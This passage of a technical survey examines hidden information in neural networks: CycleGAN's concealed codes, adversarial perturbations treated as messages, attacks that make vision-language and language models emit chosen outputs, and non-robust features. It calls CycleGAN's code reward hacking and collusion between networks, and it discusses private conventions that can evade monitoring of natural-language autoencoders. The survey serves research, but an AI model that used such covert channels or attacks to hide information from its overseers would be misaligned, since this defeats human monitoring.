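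During training, the map also passes from *F* to *G* as unrounded numbers. A value can be 128.3 instead of 128, so the hidden signal can use differences too small for an ordinary image file to store. The capacity calculated for whole-number images therefore does not limit what *F* can send at this stage. Rounding the map during training would cause the same problem that JPEG's rounding caused for HiDDeN.

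Rounding each value to a whole number adds an error of about 0.29 steps, a tenth of the noise at which *V* levelled off. Chu and colleagues did not test rounding by itself, so we don't know how much of the photograph would survive saving the map as an uncompressed file and reloading it.

### Why the discriminator did not stop it

The map discriminator should penalize any feature that generated maps have and real ones lack. The extra pattern was such a feature, since it was clearly visible once Chu and colleagues increased the contrast. The discriminator's 70×70-pixel patches were also large enough to contain it.

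Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that the discriminator's task may be too hard because it never sees a real and a generated image with the same content. If it could compare the genuine map of a street with the generated one, the faint pattern would be the obvious difference. Instead it sees maps of different places and has to learn how much variation is normal for maps in general. The researchers contrast this with systems that give the discriminator the class of object in each image, along with real and generated examples of each class.

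Meanwhile, training also adjusts *F* using the discriminator's output. When the discriminator begins to detect one kind of pattern, *F* shifts towards patterns that are harder to detect. Training tends to preserve any faint signal that gets past the discriminator and lowers the cycle-consistency loss.

Even a perfect discriminator would not necessarily prevent *F* from hiding information in the maps. The discriminator corresponds to Eve, the warden in Cachin's definition of secure steganography, who can detect a hidden message only if it changes the distribution of images. Suppose that genuine maps come in two equally common shades of grey. *F* could use the darker shade for photographs with white roofs and the lighter one for the rest. If half the photographs had white roofs, the generated maps would have the same distribution as the genuine ones, but each would still reveal one bit about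 its photograph. A perfect discriminator would, however, limit the hidden information to the variation that genuine maps already have.

### The same behaviour in other translators

Bashkirova and colleagues looked for hidden signals in two more translation systems, UNIT and MUNIT. UNIT converts both kinds of image into a shared internal code, then decodes it as the other kind. MUNIT extends UNIT by separating an image's content from its style. The original MUNIT had no explicit cycle-consistency loss, so they added one, which also made its translations more reliable. Their findings about MUNIT apply to this modified version.

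They used the aerial photographs and maps again, along with 10,000 frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto* (GTA). Each game frame has a matching segmentation map, a simplified picture that gives each category, such as road or building, its own flat colour. In the map it made from one frame, CycleGAN coloured a car partly as a building and partly as a tree, but when it translated this incorrect map back into a game frame, the car reappeared intact. The car could not have come from the visible map, which did not show one.

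One of their tests replaces every colour in the generated map with the nearest colour used in genuine maps, which removes faint variation within flat areas but leaves the visible regions largely in place. They then measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The other test adds noise of increasing strength, up to about 25 steps, and sums the resulting changes in the reconstruction. Higher scores on either test suggest greater reliance on a faint signal. The figures after ± show the spread.

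| Translator | Palette test, GTA | Palette test, aerial photographs | Noise test, GTA | Noise test, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 ± 6.1 | 21.8 ± 5.2 | 447 | 251 |
| UNIT | 6.4 ± 11.7 | 19.6 ± 6.1 | 362 | 528 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 2.5 ± 8.9 | 21.4 ± 7.9 | 245 | 687 |

On aerial photographs, all three systems lost about the same amount of accuracy when the faint variation disappeared. On the game frames, the palette test gives clear evidence only for CycleGAN, because the spread of the UNIT and MUNIT results is larger than their averages.

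The noise test is weaker evidence, because a network can be sensitive to noise without relying on hidden information. UNIT was also very sensitive to noise when it translated a segmentation map into a game frame and back. A game frame already shows everything in the segmentation map, so this round trip does not require any hidden information.

### A code where none was needed

Chu and colleagues attribute the hidden signal to a difference in entropy. Aerial photographs vary in more ways than maps do, so a one-to-one translation between them may be impossible, and the hidden signal supplies the information that the map would otherwise lack. If this difference were the only cause, the signal should disappear when the two image collections are equally varied.

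Bashkirova and colleagues tested such a case with computer-generated pictures of two actors performing the same 20 actions. The background, lighting and viewpoint were the same for both, so each picture of one actor had exactly one counterpart of the other. They report that CycleGAN still hid information in its translations. They base this on a noise-test score of 6.5, which fell to 1.1 when they added noise during training to counter the hidden signal.

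The score of 6.5 is far below the 251 for aerial photographs and the 447 for game frames. Scores from different datasets are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests that a difference in entropy makes the behaviour much stronger. The evidence for a hidden signal between the actors is also indirect, because UNIT was fragile even on a round trip that required no hidden information. In their conclusion, Bashkirova and colleagues mention only cases where many images share one translation.

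If the result is right, a plausible explanation is that the cycle-consistency loss rewards any code that *G* can reverse, whether or not the visible translation is correct. To translate one actor into the other properly, *F* has to learn how each pose looks on a different body. Leaving faint traces of the original picture may be easier to learn, and it lowers the loss immediately. So a difference in entropy makes hidden information necessary for an accurate round trip, but training may produce some even when a solution without it exists.

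### Nobody counted the bits

Neither study measured how much information the maps carried. Bashkirova and colleagues say there is no direct way to do so, because nobody can separate the hidden signal from the rest of the translated image. *F* produces the map and the signal together, so there is no clean version of the map to subtract.

It would still be possible to find a lower limit. The trees in the grass field already give one of two bits, because *G* drew the right picture in all four cases, with a tree in the first spot, the second, both or neither. A larger test could add or remove hundreds of small details independently, check that the visible map stays the same, and count how many of them *G* gets right. If it got all of 500 details right, the map would have carried at least 500 bits.

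The true figure is probably much higher. Chu and colleagues describe the original and reconstructed photographs as nearly identical, and the compression network mentioned earlier uses up to 10,240 bits for a picture of similar size. The visible map supplies some of that information, and the patterns *G* learned from aerial photographs in training supply more, but neither can supply the positions of the dots on a particular roof. The hidden signal may therefore amount to thousands of bits, though this is only a guess about the achieved rate.

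### A small example of misalignment

Some AI safety researchers treat the case as a simple model of misalignment, in which a system does what its training measures rather than what its designers intended. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include it among 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions. They class it as collusion between networks and as reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the score measures success. Most of the better-known examples of reward hacking come from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. CycleGAN is a useful example because it shows the same problem in a system that only translates pictures.

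CycleGAN's designers wanted the visible map to hold the information, but the loss measured only whether the photograph was recovered. Part of the task was impossible to do as they intended, and the networks learned another way to lower the loss. The maps looked right and the reconstructions looked excellent, so the usual checks would have suggested that training had gone well. One practical lesson is to look for other training tasks that cannot be done as intended, although the result with the two actors suggests that tasks that can be are not necessarily safe either.

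The comparison has limits. The signal is faint because the discriminator penalises maps that look wrong. People fail to see it as a side effect, not because CycleGAN was trained to deceive them. It was also unusually easy for the networks to develop a code, since training adjusted both together and used exact information about how *G* would respond to each value *F* produced. Systems that train separately, or communicate through text, do not have this advantage.

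Bashkirova and colleagues' measurements show that CycleGAN learned a good part of the intended translation. On aerial photographs, its maps had an average accuracy of 23.3% across the classes, compared with 30.1% for pix2pix, which learned from matched pairs. On the game frames, the figures were 22.6% and 40.4%. Dharna and colleagues therefore also go too far when they write that the hidden signal took the place of learning the translation. The signal supplemented the visible translation, though it may well have made it worse.

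Based on their experiments, Chu and colleagues warn that whenever one network's output feeds into another and the first is trained to improve the second's result, the first may learn to exploit the second's sensitivity to adversarial changes. They suggest also checking for this with perceptual losses, which use a network to measure how similar two images look. The attacks on LPIPS show that such measures are easy to distort.

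### Newer cycles

Some translation systems based on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, do not use the cycle-consistency loss. One is CycleDiffusion, which *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026) compares with other methods for converting microscope images of tissue from one stain to another. CycleDiffusion trains a separate diffusion model for each kind of image, and without the cycle-consistency loss, nothing in its training rewards a hidden signal. To translate an image, it runs the model for the original stain backwards to turn the image into a noise-like code, then runs the model for the target stain forwards from that code.

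The information may remain even if the reward is removed. If both of these steps were perfectly reversible, the translated image would completely determine the original, so a map made from a photograph would have to keep every detail of the photograph, perhaps in variations too faint to see. In practice each step is only approximately reversible, and it would take an experiment to find out how much detail survives.

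Other recent systems reintroduce the incentive to hide information. *CycleDiff* (2025) adds a cycle-consistency loss and a perceptual loss on the reconstructed image to a diffusion-based translator. *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) uses a cycle between text and images. A model generates a picture from a written prompt, the picture is captioned, and the model receives a higher reward if the caption agrees with the prompt. In principle, the picture could contain faint patterns that help the captioner. But this model learns from a score for each attempt instead of exact information about every colour value, which should make such patterns much harder to find. The incentive alone is not evidence that either system hides anything.

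A recent test for hidden codes in a cycle used text instead of images. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal activations in English and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. As with CycleGAN, training rewarded an accurate round trip, so the two models could have learned a code that only they could decode.

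The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. A code that depended on exact wording should not survive these changes, yet the reconstructions became only slightly worse, and this difference did not grow during training. The researchers had first trained both models on ordinary summaries, and a penalty kept the descriptions close to normal language. Without that initial training, some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers think a hidden code would probably emerge if they pushed the training hard enough.

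In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested two publicly released pairs of this kind by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that had not trained with the model that wrote them. For the pair built for the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did as well as the original one. For the pair built for Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that it and the writer had developed a partly private convention.

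Denamganaï also proves that a reconstruction score cannot rule out such conventions. Suppose the writer swaps the words "cat" and "dog", and the reader swaps them back before reconstructing. The reconstructions and the score stay the same, but an outsider now reads the wrong animal. The same argument applies to CycleGAN. If *F* scrambled its maps reversibly and *G* unscrambled them, the loss for the round trip from photograph to map and back would not change.

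## Adversarial perturbations as messages to a network not trained to read them

CycleGAN's two translators learned their code together, as do the encoder and decoder of a watermarking system. An ordinary image classifier is trained only to label photographs, but a faint change to a photograph can still determine its output. The amount of information a sender can transmit this way depends largely on how many different outputs the network can give and how many of them the sender can produce.

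### How tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each colour value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Suppose that no value may change by more than ε. The total changes most if every value with a positive weight rises by ε and every value with a negative weight falls by ε:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i) = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

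Here *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of colour values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this sum to explain why classifiers are so sensitive. The limit ε does not depend on image size, but the effect on the total grows in proportion to *n*.

A coin-toss pattern also moves every value by ε, but about half of its contributions to the total are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The total typically changes by only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which grows in proportion to √*n*. If all the weights are the same size, the aligned pattern has √*n* times as much effect, which is a factor of 443 for 196,608 values. If the weights follow a bell curve, the factor is about 354. With weights of ±0.001 and a change of one step per value, the aligned pattern shifts the total by 197 and a coin-toss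 pattern typically shifts it by 0.44.

Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography". The weights act as the key to a code nobody designed, because the total responds strongly to a faint signal that matches them and hardly at all to much larger signals that don't. The linear decoder in Petrov and colleagues' grey-image test read each bit the same way, but its weights had been trained for that purpose. Matching the perturbation to the weights makes the cat-or-dog answer much easier to control, but the answer is still only one bit, however large the image is.

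Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers build deep networks, which are not linear, from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so a small perturbation has a nearly linear effect. They changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph by altering the photograph's pixel values by about one step. They also tested whether random noise could replace aligned changes in training. A network trained on handwritten digits with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of digits with aligned changes, about the same as a network trained without noise.

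In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended the √*n* rule to deep networks. They proved that if an attacker can use only *m* randomly chosen directions out of *n*, the smallest change that alters the class is about √(*n*/*m*) times as large as with all *n*. The proof requires the boundaries between classes to be fairly flat. In tests on four networks, with *m* as low as a hundredth of *n*, the average results were within 10% of the prediction.

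An attacker restricted to 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only ten times as large, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the pattern. Fawzi and colleagues built one entirely from scaled and shifted copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The pattern was too faint to notice, but it made a network label a photograph as a pineapple. Many different perturbations lead to the same label, so the label conveys very little about which one the sender used.

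### Why image size is not the whole explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the total for the unaltered image also grows in proportion to *n*. If weights and colour values keep the same distribution, the perturbation's share of the total stays constant. To test this, they enlarged pictures of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which gave each picture over 50 times as many values. Making a linear classifier mislabel 99% of the digits took a root-mean-square change of about 42 steps in the small pictures and 40 in the large ones.

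They also made pictures whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. By the same calculation, an aligned pattern affects this classifier far more than a random one does. But it has to turn the whole right half mid-grey before the class changes, which anyone would notice. The √*n* rule compares two patterns of equal size, so it does not establish that the more effective one is small enough to be invisible.

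Tanay and Griffin propose that a classifier is vulnerable when it gives weight to directions in which natural images hardly vary. This makes little difference on ordinary photographs, so training need not correct it, but an artificial change along such a direction can have a large effect. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) deliberately gave this weakness to a network that recognises house numbers, making it more sensitive along 32 such directions. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 92.0%, but the median perturbation needed to change its answer fell from 6.9 steps per colour value to 0.3, which is so small that rounding to whole numbers would erase most of it. Accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to which faint signals a network responds to.

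The same researchers also took the phrase "accidental steganography" literally and built a linear decoder for 32×32 colour photographs. It amplifies the signal along up to 1,024 of the 3,072 directions in pixel space, those in which training photographs vary least, and maps it onto the main components of a visible picture. An ordinary photograph passes through almost unchanged, but adding a suitable faint signal makes the decoder output a different photograph. Because the output is a whole picture, a faint signal can convey far more than it could through a classifier, which outputs only a label. Chu and colleagues used CycleGAN's map-to-photograph translator in a similar way, optimising maps to make it produce a chosen photograph.

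### One perturbation, a hundred labels

A 1,000-class classifier's decision about one image conveys at most about 10 bits. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, conveyed much more information with a single perturbation by adding it to many images. He randomly chose a target class for each image, then searched for one perturbation that would make the network classify every image as its target. With a standard 1,000-class network and 224×224-pixel images, this worked for every image in batches of up to about 160.

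A receiver with the same classifier and the same list of images could use this as a code. The sender adds the perturbation to a photograph that the receiver already has. The receiver subtracts the original, adds the difference to each image on the list, and writes down the classes. With 100 images and 1,000 classes, the number of possible results is 1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰, so the perturbation carries

$$100 \times \log_2 1000 \approx 997\ \text{bits}$$

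For 160 images the figure is about 1,594 bits. Fort's success with random targets suggests that a sender could reach most of the possible results, though he did not send messages this way.

Fort used the same numbers to estimate how many separate regions, each with its own confident class, surround an image in the space of possible images. In his model, a random perturbation takes any one image to its target with probability 1/*C*, where *C* is the number of classes, and takes all *n* images to their targets with probability (1/*C*)ⁿ. Finding a perturbation that works therefore requires about

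$$N \approx C^n = \exp(n \log C)$$

regions to choose from. (Here *n* counts images, not colour values.) For 100 images this gives 10³⁰⁰ regions around each one.

The figure of 997 bits is better supported than the figure of 10³⁰⁰ regions. Each perturbation produces only one list of classes, so reaching every list requires at least 10³⁰⁰ different perturbations. But each image could have far fewer regions around it. Suppose every image had only 1,000 regions, one for each class, with flat boundaries running in different directions for different images. One hundred images would then involve about 100,000 directions, and a perturbation has 150,528 colour values, enough to control the movement along each direction independently. Perturbations could therefore reach all 10³⁰⁰ lists with only 1,000 regions around each image.

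Fort describes the largest changes in these perturbations as "still pretty large" compared with the usual limit of 8 steps. Changes within that limit can encode about 615,000 bits in an image of this size, so even 1,594 bits is less than 0.3% of the capacity.

At higher resolution, one perturbation could change the classification of more images, with a smaller maximum change to any value. Judging by eye from a graph, Fort suggests that the number of images grew with the logarithm of the resolution. If so, each doubling of width and height adds the same number of images, while the capacity at a fixed PSNR quadruples. He warns that these counts may be too high because he attacked 1,024 images at once, and the search could favour those that were easiest to change.

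Fort also trained one network on real labels and another on randomly shuffled ones. The network trained on shuffled labels was easier to attack, and a single perturbation could change its classification of more images. A network can therefore respond to such perturbations without learning anything meaningful about its classes, although this does not settle whether perturbations of ordinary networks use real patterns in the data. Replacing the photographs with random noise made no visible difference. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced the number of images whose classification a single perturbation could change.

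The receiver doesn't need a list of images. In another experiment, Fort added one perturbation to a single photograph at ten strengths, and the network assigned it a different class of his choosing at each strength. Ten choices from 1,000 classes amount to about 100 bits. He also mixed two perturbations in different proportions to make a grid of 288 images whose classes spelled "AGI" and outlined a tortoise.

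### Spelling out a message with a classifier

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Embedding*, used a classifier to read hidden messages. In the basic version, the sender writes the message in base 10 and perturbs one image for each digit, so that a 10-class network assigns the image to the class with that number. The classifier serves as the secret key. Each image carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and the attack succeeded on 99% of attempts.

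Other networks decoded the messages poorly, so the code is mostly specific to one particular network. A network with the same design but different parameters gave the intended class for 23.7% of images, and one with another design did so for 12.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. None of 100 further networks exceeded 37%.

Ghamizi and colleagues also controlled the order in which the network ranks its classes, to fit more data into each image. The most likely class gives the first digit, the next most likely gives the second, and so on. They report a density of up to "10 bits per pixel" for this method, but their calculations divide by the number of colour values, which is 3,072 for a 32×32 image, so the unit should be bits per colour value.

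| Scheme | Bits per image | Bits per value | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class out of 10 | 3.3 | 0.001 | 99% of attempts succeeded |
| First seven ranks out of 10 | 19.2 | 0.006 | 0.8% of images worked |
| First nine ranks out of 10 | 29.8 | 0.0097 | A ranking holds at most 21.8 bits |
| Ranking of 10,000 classes | 30,720 | 10 | The image file holds 24,576 bits |

The claim of 10 bits per value cannot be right for ordinary images, which store only eight bits per value. Ghamizi and colleagues calculated it for a 10,000-class network and did not send messages at that density. Their figure for nine ranks is also impossible. A class cannot appear twice in a ranking, but their figure is nine times log₂ 10, which allows any of the ten classes at every rank. There are only 10! = 3,628,800 ways to rank ten classes, which is 21.8 bits.

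Their own method for splitting up messages starts a new image whenever a digit repeats. In a random message with 10,000 possible digits, the first repeat comes after about 125 digits on average. An image would then carry about 1,660 bits, or 0.54 bits per value, if a network could be made to rank 125 classes correctly. The receiver would also need to know where each image's digits end.

In tests, they achieved at most seven ranks, which worked for 8 of 1,000 images. The sender can check each image with the classifier and send only one that works, so the low success rate matters less. Each image sent would then carry 19.2 bits, about 1/1,600 of the announced density.

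The study also did not establish that the changes were invisible. It relied on metrics, and the average SSIM was between 0.91 and 0.94. Ghamizi and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that people may begin to notice differences once SSIM falls below 0.96.

### Fine patterns and coarse ones

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a network misclassify most images when added to them. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021), by Zhang (not the Zhang of LPIPS), Benz and colleagues, compared these perturbations with the patterns produced by a trained hiding system. That system turns a secret picture into a faint pattern that a sender can add to any photograph, and a decoder recovers the secret picture from the result.

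The researchers used the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves of different fineness. Photographs consist mostly of coarse waves, while both kinds of perturbation consisted mostly of fine ones, so a receiver can separate the perturbation from the photograph even though the photograph is much stronger. When the researchers made the secret picture ten times fainter without making it finer, a decoder could recover the picture when given it alone, but not after it had been added to a photograph.

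Fine detail in the cover interferes with the signal. The average error in a recovered picture was 1.9 steps with a flat-colour cover, 3.5 with a photograph, and 98 with random noise. Similarly, a universal perturbation meant to make a network classify every image as a red panda succeeded on almost all images in the most vulnerable classes, but on only about 40% of images in the most resistant ones, such as peacocks, whose feathers have fine, repetitive patterns.

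Zhang and colleagues then removed the coarse waves from one universal perturbation, and the share of images it fooled fell only from 94.4% to 90.1%. Removing the fine waves weakened it much more. They also combined the coarse waves of one photograph with the fine waves of another. The result looked like the first photograph to people, but in one version a network gave the correct label for the second photograph 20.4% of the time and for the first 0.5% of the time.

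In a further experiment, an encoder learned to make a pattern that both misled classifiers and carried a secret picture. Classifiers misclassified 85% to 96% of photographs with the pattern added, while a separate decoder could still recover the secret picture from the same image with an average error of 9 to 14 steps. The amount of information recovered therefore depended on which network processed the image.

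Adversarial perturbations can also be coarse. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to universal perturbations. They acknowledge earlier work by Yin and colleagues, who found that perturbations made for individual images are not always fine, and that networks trained only on blurred images can still classify accurately. Other researchers had made successful perturbations from coarse waves alone. Tanay and Griffin point out that the perturbations that fooled linear classifiers of handwritten digits were also mostly coarse.

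Their explanation in terms of directions with little natural variation covers more of these cases. Such directions are often fine patterns in photographs, and in the digit pictures they include the edge pixels, which are always black. Tanay and colleagues showed that they could modify a network so that a tiny change to the top-left pixel determined its answer, without affecting its answers on ordinary digits.

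### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. It has many more possible answers than a classifier has labels, so an image could in principle convey far more information through the model's answer. Measuring how much is difficult because studies usually report only how often an attack succeeds. If the receiver already knows the only possible target sentence, whether the model outputs it conveys at most one bit, however long the sentence is.

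Random word sequences give a better measure, because the model cannot use its knowledge of language to fill in missing words. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) used such sequences as target outputs for the model InternVL-2.5. When the model received the same question used to prepare the image, the success rate stayed above 90% for sequences of up to 60 words, then fell as the length approached 100. It fell more sharply with length when the model received an unrelated question. If each word came from a list of 1,000 equally likely words, a 60-word sequence would contain about 600 bits.

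The result depends on the question at smaller limits too. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) tested two Qwen models with changes of at most 4 steps. Perturbations optimised for one answer worked best on the question they were made for, but when asked to describe the image freely, the model did not give the intended object as the main one. A method that aimed to replace the object in the model's internal representation did better on all the other questions. Making a model give one chosen answer is therefore weak evidence that the image conveys the intended object to it in general.

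Models also differ widely in how easily they are misled. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tried to make models describe one image as if it were another, randomly chosen one. This succeeded more than 45% of the time with Granite-Vision at the larger perturbation limits, but only about 2% of the time with Phi-3.5-Vision at every limit.

Large changes inside a model may not change its answers. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026), the model first converts a medical image into tokens from a fixed list. The smallest perturbation tested changed almost all of the tokens, yet the model still answered most questions about the type of image and part of the body correctly. Another kind of perturbation changed just as many tokens but moved the representation about half as far, and it did not change the answers.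 Counting changed tokens would greatly overstate how much information reached the answer.

*Semantic Router* (2025) examined the "information capacity" of a single perturbation that steers different inputs to different outputs. It used patches and frames rather than faint changes to the whole image. With eight targets, the success of a 1,600-pixel corner patch fell to zero on two models, while a 7,056-pixel frame did better. Assigning one of eight targets to each of eight inputs would take at most 24 bits, although the patch stores 38,400 bits.

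The most direct count in bits comes from text-only language models. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) altered the list of numbers that represents one input token to try to make the model produce a random sequence of output tokens. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, altering the numbers for one input token could set about 119 output tokens, the length at which the success rate fell to 50%. Each output token was a choice from about 50,000, or 15.6 bits, for a total of roughly 1,860 bits.

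Fort divides the number of bits the attacker controls by the number of output bits those bits determine. The ratio was between 15 and 25 for five Pythia models and reached 49 for another model. Fort counts all 16 bits of each stored number as controlled by the attacker, although the model may not use them all.

Many vision-language models insert image data in the same way, as lists of numbers among the text tokens, so Fort expects them to have a similar weakness. But his attacks changed those numbers directly and did not have to be invisible. A faint perturbation must first pass through the image encoder, so it may be able to produce only some of the same values. To measure the achieved rate for images, researchers would have to repeat the test with random word sequences of known entropy and keep the changes within a fixed limit, such as 8 steps.

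## Invisible patterns that predict labels: non-robust features

Ordinary training unintentionally makes image classifiers highly sensitive to faint perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that much of this sensitivity helps classifiers label natural photographs correctly, because the photographs contain faint patterns that tend to occur with particular classes. An adversarial perturbation can then fool a classifier by adding one class's pattern to a picture of another class.

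### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

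It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of permitted perturbations, for example those below a certain L2 norm. A useful, non-robust feature has ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore reverse its correlation with the label using only permitted perturbations.

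Suppose a fine texture makes certain pixels half a step brighter than average in cat photographs and half a step darker in dog photographs. Brightening those pixels by one step in a dog photograph gives it the cat texture. Ear shape also predicts the class, but changing a dog's ears to look like a cat's would be visible to anyone.

Many weak features together can predict a label well. A feature that is always +1 or −1, with ρ = 0.2, indicates the correct one of two equally common classes 60% of the time, which gives only 0.03 bits about the label. But a majority vote among a hundred such features with independent errors is right about 98% of the time. Ordinary training rewards any feature that improves the predictions, whether or not people can see it.

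### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether faint patterns alone can teach a network to classify, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target class *t* and used projected gradient descent to alter the picture slightly so that the network classified it as *t*.
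3. They labelled the altered picture *t*. A picture that plainly shows a dog might now have the label "frog".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, then tested it on untouched photographs with correct labels.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs of animals into nine groups. The L2 limit for CIFAR-10 was 0.5 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is a root-mean-square change of 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, or a PSNR of 40.9 dB. For Restricted ImageNet the limit was 3, or about 2 steps at 224×224 pixels. The researchers call the altered pictures nearly indistinguishable from the originals and show samples to support this.

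They chose *t* in two ways. When *t* is random, a picture's visible content does not predict its label. When *t* is fixed, each class gets the label of the next one, so every dog is labelled "frog" and every cat "deer". The visible content then predicts the wrong label perfectly, and a network that learned only from it would fail on the test photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
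|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random *t* | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed *t* | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed *t* is more surprising because the network relied on the faint pattern even though the visible content pointed to a different label. It gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test photographs and the shifted label, which it would have given if it had relied on the visible content, to only 16.2%.

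As a control, the researchers computed the perturbations from a network trained to resist attacks, which should not respond to non-robust features. With a fixed *t*, the new network's accuracy fell to 5.8%, and it gave the shifted label to 65.5% of the photographs.

The two networks do not need the same design. Ilyas and colleagues trained five different architectures on the fixed-*t* pictures. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones whose ordinarily trained versions were fooled most often by the original network's adversarial perturbations. This suggests that such perturbations transfer between networks because networks that learn from similar photographs pick up similar faint patterns. Separately trained networks share a code that comes from the photographs, whereas CycleGAN's translators developed theirs by training together.

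### How many bits the labels hold

A label from ten equally common classes holds at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Fano's inequality turns a classifier's accuracy into a minimum amount of information. Suppose the classifier is wrong with probability *p* and there are *K* classes. Someone who knows its answer still needs to know whether it is right, which takes at most *h*(*p*) bits, and, if it is wrong, which of the other *K* − 1 classes is correct. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most

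$$H(Y \mid \hat Y) \le h(p) + p\log_2(K-1)$$

At 63.3% accuracy, *p* is 0.367 and the two terms add up to 0.95 + 1.16 = 2.11 bits. The network's answer therefore gives at least 3.32 − 2.11 = 1.21 bits of information about the label of each untouched photograph. By the same calculation, the fixed-*t* network gives at least 0.55 bits and the ordinary network at least 2.90.

The Restricted ImageNet accuracies guarantee less information than they seem to, because the classes are unequal in size. Of the dataset's 203 original ImageNet categories, 118 are dog breeds or similar animals grouped as "dog". If every category supplies equally many test photographs, the label holds only about 2.1 bits, and always answering "dog" is right 58% of the time. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 87.9% then guarantees about 1.2 bits of information about the label, and 64.4% guarantees less than 0.1. The true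 amount could be larger, since the inequality assumes the least informative pattern of errors. The fixed-*t* network could not have learned to answer "dog" from the label frequencies, because the dog pictures all had another label.

The random labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures add up to about 166,000 bits. Anyone with the original network could read them back from the altered pictures, provided the attack had succeeded on each one. A single large image can hold the same amount, but here it is spread over 50,000 small ones, at about 0.001 bits per colour value. Each picture could hold roughly 10,000 bits at this perturbation limit, 3,000 times the size of its label.

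With a fixed *t*, someone who recognises the animal and knows the rule gains no information from the perturbation, because they can already work out the label from the visible picture. A network can still learn from the perturbation. The experiment shows that networks can use signals people miss, but it doesn't show that these signals carry many bits per image.

### Taking the faint patterns out

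If faint patterns in the data make networks vulnerable, removing them should make an ordinary network harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues tried this using a robust network, one trained on attacked images. For each training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until the robust network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way, then gave the adjusted photograph the training photograph's label. In this "robustified" dataset, the features that the robust network uses still predict the label. Other features should not predict it, because they come mostly from the unrelated photograph.

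They then trained an ordinary network on the robustified pictures. For comparison, they built a second dataset the same way from an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs, with the attacker's L2 limit in the last two columns.

| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Robust, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
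| Ordinary, robustified data | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, data built from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data therefore made the network considerably more resistant to small attacks, but this resistance does not extend to larger ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps. The network trained on robustified data classified only 2.0% of the attacked photographs correctly, compared with 61.6% for a robustly trained network.

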